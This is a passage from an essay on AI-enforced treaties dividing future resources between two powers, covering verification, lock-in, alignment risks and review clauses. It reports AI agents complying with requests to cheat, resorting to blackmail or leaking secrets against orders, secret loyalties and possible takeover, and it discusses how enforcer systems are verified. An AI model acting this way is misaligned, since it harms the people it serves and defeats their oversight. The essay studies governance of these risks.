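This argument assumes that one institution already has uncontested military and economic power. A and B could create such an institution by handing over their armed forces to a common enforcer. They could then no longer attack each other, but they also couldn't resist the enforcer.

Forethought thinks that two countries could instead keep their own forces and bind themselves by treaty. They would build AI systems that understood the treaty and aimed to enforce it, store copies in several places, and use the originals to check later versions. They would also have to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI system and robot on both sides obeyed the treaty.

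Verifying most of a party's military systems isn't enough. Suppose one party, A, declares a million systems, 1% of which secretly serve A alone. If inspectors can recognise a disloyal system when they examine it, they have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 500. But sampling the declared systems cannot find a machine that A never declared. If A hides one machine that can copy itself, and the number of copies doubles every month, A will have about a million of them in 20 months.

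Researchers are studying how to verify more modest treaties, which would limit AI development or use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) asks readers to assume that the most capable states will try to get round each safeguard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds many proposed safeguards but little clarity about how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. A treaty dividing future resources would need to solve the same problem for every weapon and factory.

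Inspections can also reveal military secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their own government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. States would then need fewer intrusive inspections of what their rivals do, but they would still have to check that the agents were built this way.

Without such limits, AI agents might make treaties less reliable than they are now. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, talk to journalists or worry about prosecution. An AI agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law has none of these restraints. *Treaty-Following AI* also reports experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

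*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns security features built into AI chips, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. In the first, the chips only help to verify compliance, and other states retaliate against a breach. In the second, the chips enforce the rules directly. If A becomes so strong that it no longer fears retaliation, verification can warn B of a breach but can't protect B from it, so only direct enforcement could replace the promise that A was unable to make.

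The power to amend the treaty matters as much as the power to enforce it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a US–China agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members of an Executive Council have the authority to modify the agreement and verify compliance. If A and B set up a similar council that decided by majority vote, whoever gained a majority could legally take the other's share.

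### What the treaty has to fix

Perfect enforcement preserves only what the agreement specifies. If AI systems permanently prevent A and B from seizing each other's stars, B can still sell all its stars to A, or A's followers can all adopt B's values. The parties therefore have to choose what to keep fixed, such as the ban on seizure, the division of stars, or their followers' values.

| What the treaty fixes | What the enforcers must check | What can still change |
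|---|---|---|
| Secure ownership of territory | Seizures | Who owns it after sales and bets, how productive it is, and what its owners value |
| Growth of each party's wealth | Saving, returns and hidden assets | How many minds share that wealth, and their values |
| Entry of new value holders | Who made each new mind, and why | The relative wealth of those already admitted |
| Use of each share | Whether it still serves the assigned values | The sizes of the shares |
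| Total resources each party ever uses | Accounts covering all of history | Who owns what at any one time |

A treaty that fixed everything would prevent trades that both parties want, such as letting an impatient B consume more early and less later. If the treaty fixed only the total each party uses, they could make that trade, but B's values might then be absent from most of the future.

Some of these rules are also much harder to enforce than others. A telescope may show who occupies a star, but even A's followers may disagree about whether the society there still serves A's values.

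Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. A treaty could therefore keep the borders fixed while each side's followers voted on what to do inside them. This would be simpler to enforce than a fixed set of uses and would leave room for moral progress, but each side's voters could also abandon the values it started with.

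The parties could also fix a minimum share instead of an exact one. Suppose A and B start with half of all resources each, and neither may ever sell, stake or spend so much that it holds less than a tenth of the total. B could then trade away four fifths of its holding, but A could never own more than 90% of all resources. The parties would still need a rule for admitting newcomers, since eight newcomers with the same guarantee would be entitled to everything that A and B had left unprotected.

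### Extending a short agreement step by step

Enforcement that lasts a million years could be built up in stages. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those to secure the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. On this view, the point of no return could come long before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

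It takes 17 such steps to pass a million years. If each step has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of completing all 17 is about 42%, and it keeps falling with each further step. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves at every step, the chance of lasting forever is about 90%. So a good chance of lasting forever requires the risk to fall fast enough from one step to the next, even if each period is longer than the last.

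According to Finnveden and colleagues, a gradual approach would let the parties spread the investment over time, improve the technology as they learn, and wait before deciding exactly what to make permanent. The first steps might also appeal to people who don't care about the distant future. If AI speeds up wars and shifts of power, leaders may need much more stable institutions even to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once those institutions exist, making them last a few thousand more years might take little extra effort.

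However, one party could use the same steps to entrench itself. If A controls the joint patrols for the first ten years, it can use that time to secure control of them for the next 20. B would need an equal role from the first step, because who holds power at that step will affect the later ones.

### Whether anyone should trust the enforcer

Enforcement by AI systems depends on solving the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. AI systems with roughly human abilities would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive safety checks because it could ban any faster competitor. Two rival powers, A and B, don't have this advantage. If A accepts slower, safer systems and B doesn't, A falls behind, so their treaty would also have to limit the kinds of AI that either may use. If alignment fails completely,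 AI systems might take over, and neither A nor B would keep its share.

Today's AI systems have a failure rate far above one in ten million a year. *Treaty-Following AI* describes tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, often against direct orders.

A perfectly obedient enforcer would still be dangerous, because if it is strong enough to stop A and B from taking everything, whoever controls it can take everything. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that the company or country that builds superintelligence might turn into something like a world government. Its governing board would probably decide matters wherever the AI's constitution was unclear. AI systems might also have secret loyalties that nobody could detect. Forethought's suggestions include buying military AI from several suppliers and balancing power within a coalition. A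 and B could likewise each keep their own enforcer, but they would then need the extensive verification that a common enforcer was meant to avoid.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) doubts that AI would make values stable. MacAskill's book, which Hanson was reviewing, argued that AI systems could preserve their values because they need never die. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software constantly decays even though it doesn't die. He adds that a world of immortal beings could still be competitive, and that to take over, one power would probably have to gain abilities very suddenly, a scenario he considers unlikely.

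*AGI and Lock-in*, published a year later, relies on long life and also on an institution that resets its systems and compares them with the originals, which no firm or city can do with its staff. This is a fairly good answer to Hanson's comparison with nations, but his point about software still partly applies. An unchanged program can fail because the world around it has changed, and restoring the original doesn't fix that. Judges restored from the originals would have to adapt the agreement to new conditions, and they might get it wrong.

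Hanson also worries that people who fear lock-in may bring it about. MacAskill recommended in his book a long period of reflection before humanity made irreversible choices, with limits on competition between values. Hanson argues that any central power able to impose those limits could also impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

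If A and B split resources and create a common enforcer to preserve both value systems, it could likewise end up preserving only one. But Hanson also accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, so a mixture isn't guaranteed without an enforcer either. His argument supports a treaty between separate powers over a single enforcer, if verification works.

No treaty can bind civilisations that haven't signed it. Hanson expects aliens to compete with our descendants in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues think even the first sighting is probably billions of years away. Under either estimate, an agreement could last for millions of years before contact. Whether the parties could keep their territory after contact would depend on how easily they could defend it.

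### Expiry dates and reviews

A treaty might also last too long. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes that we have almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for a society in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open. Dividing resources serves this aim better than a single plan for everyone, since each side can change its mind about how to use its share. But the division still fixes who gets a share, and the people who decide this may overlook minds that later generations would consider important.

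Forethought therefore suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years, because he thought the dead had no right to bind the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more recent precedent. It began under interim agreements, and other countries were more willing to join the United States because the terms were temporary. Negotiations over permanent terms started after five years, and those terms came into force four years later.

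Forethought suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a certain number of years. Calendar years may be the wrong unit once machines do most of the thinking. If AI minds run a thousand times faster than human ones, each could do 19,000 years of human thinking in 19 years.

The most important part of a review clause for A and B is what happens if they can't agree. Suppose both have linear values and each holds half the resources. By the time of the review, A would have an 80% chance of winning a war. As before, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting.

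| If the review fails | What each side can fall back on | A's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty lapses | 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B | 80% |
| The treaty continues unchanged | 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B | 50% |

If the treaty lapses, the stronger party can use the review to demand more. B can foresee this, so the commitment problem returns, and both sides have a reason to arm before each review. If the treaty continues, only changes that both sides accept can pass, and A's new strength gives it no advantage as long as the enforcers remain reliable. The parties can still correct a mistake that hurts both of them. But B can block any change that would leave it worse off, even one needed to correct an injustice to minds that have no vote.

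A and B could combine the two defaults. The ban on taking resources by force would continue whether or not a review succeeded, while rules on matters they understand poorly, such as the rights of new AI minds, would lapse unless both sides renewed them. A and B would also have to limit what anyone could do before the first review, because they could not later recall ships that had passed out of contact. Forethought proposes that new space laws include such a limit, either forbidding travel beyond the solar system without international agreement or allowing it only for verified scientific purposes.
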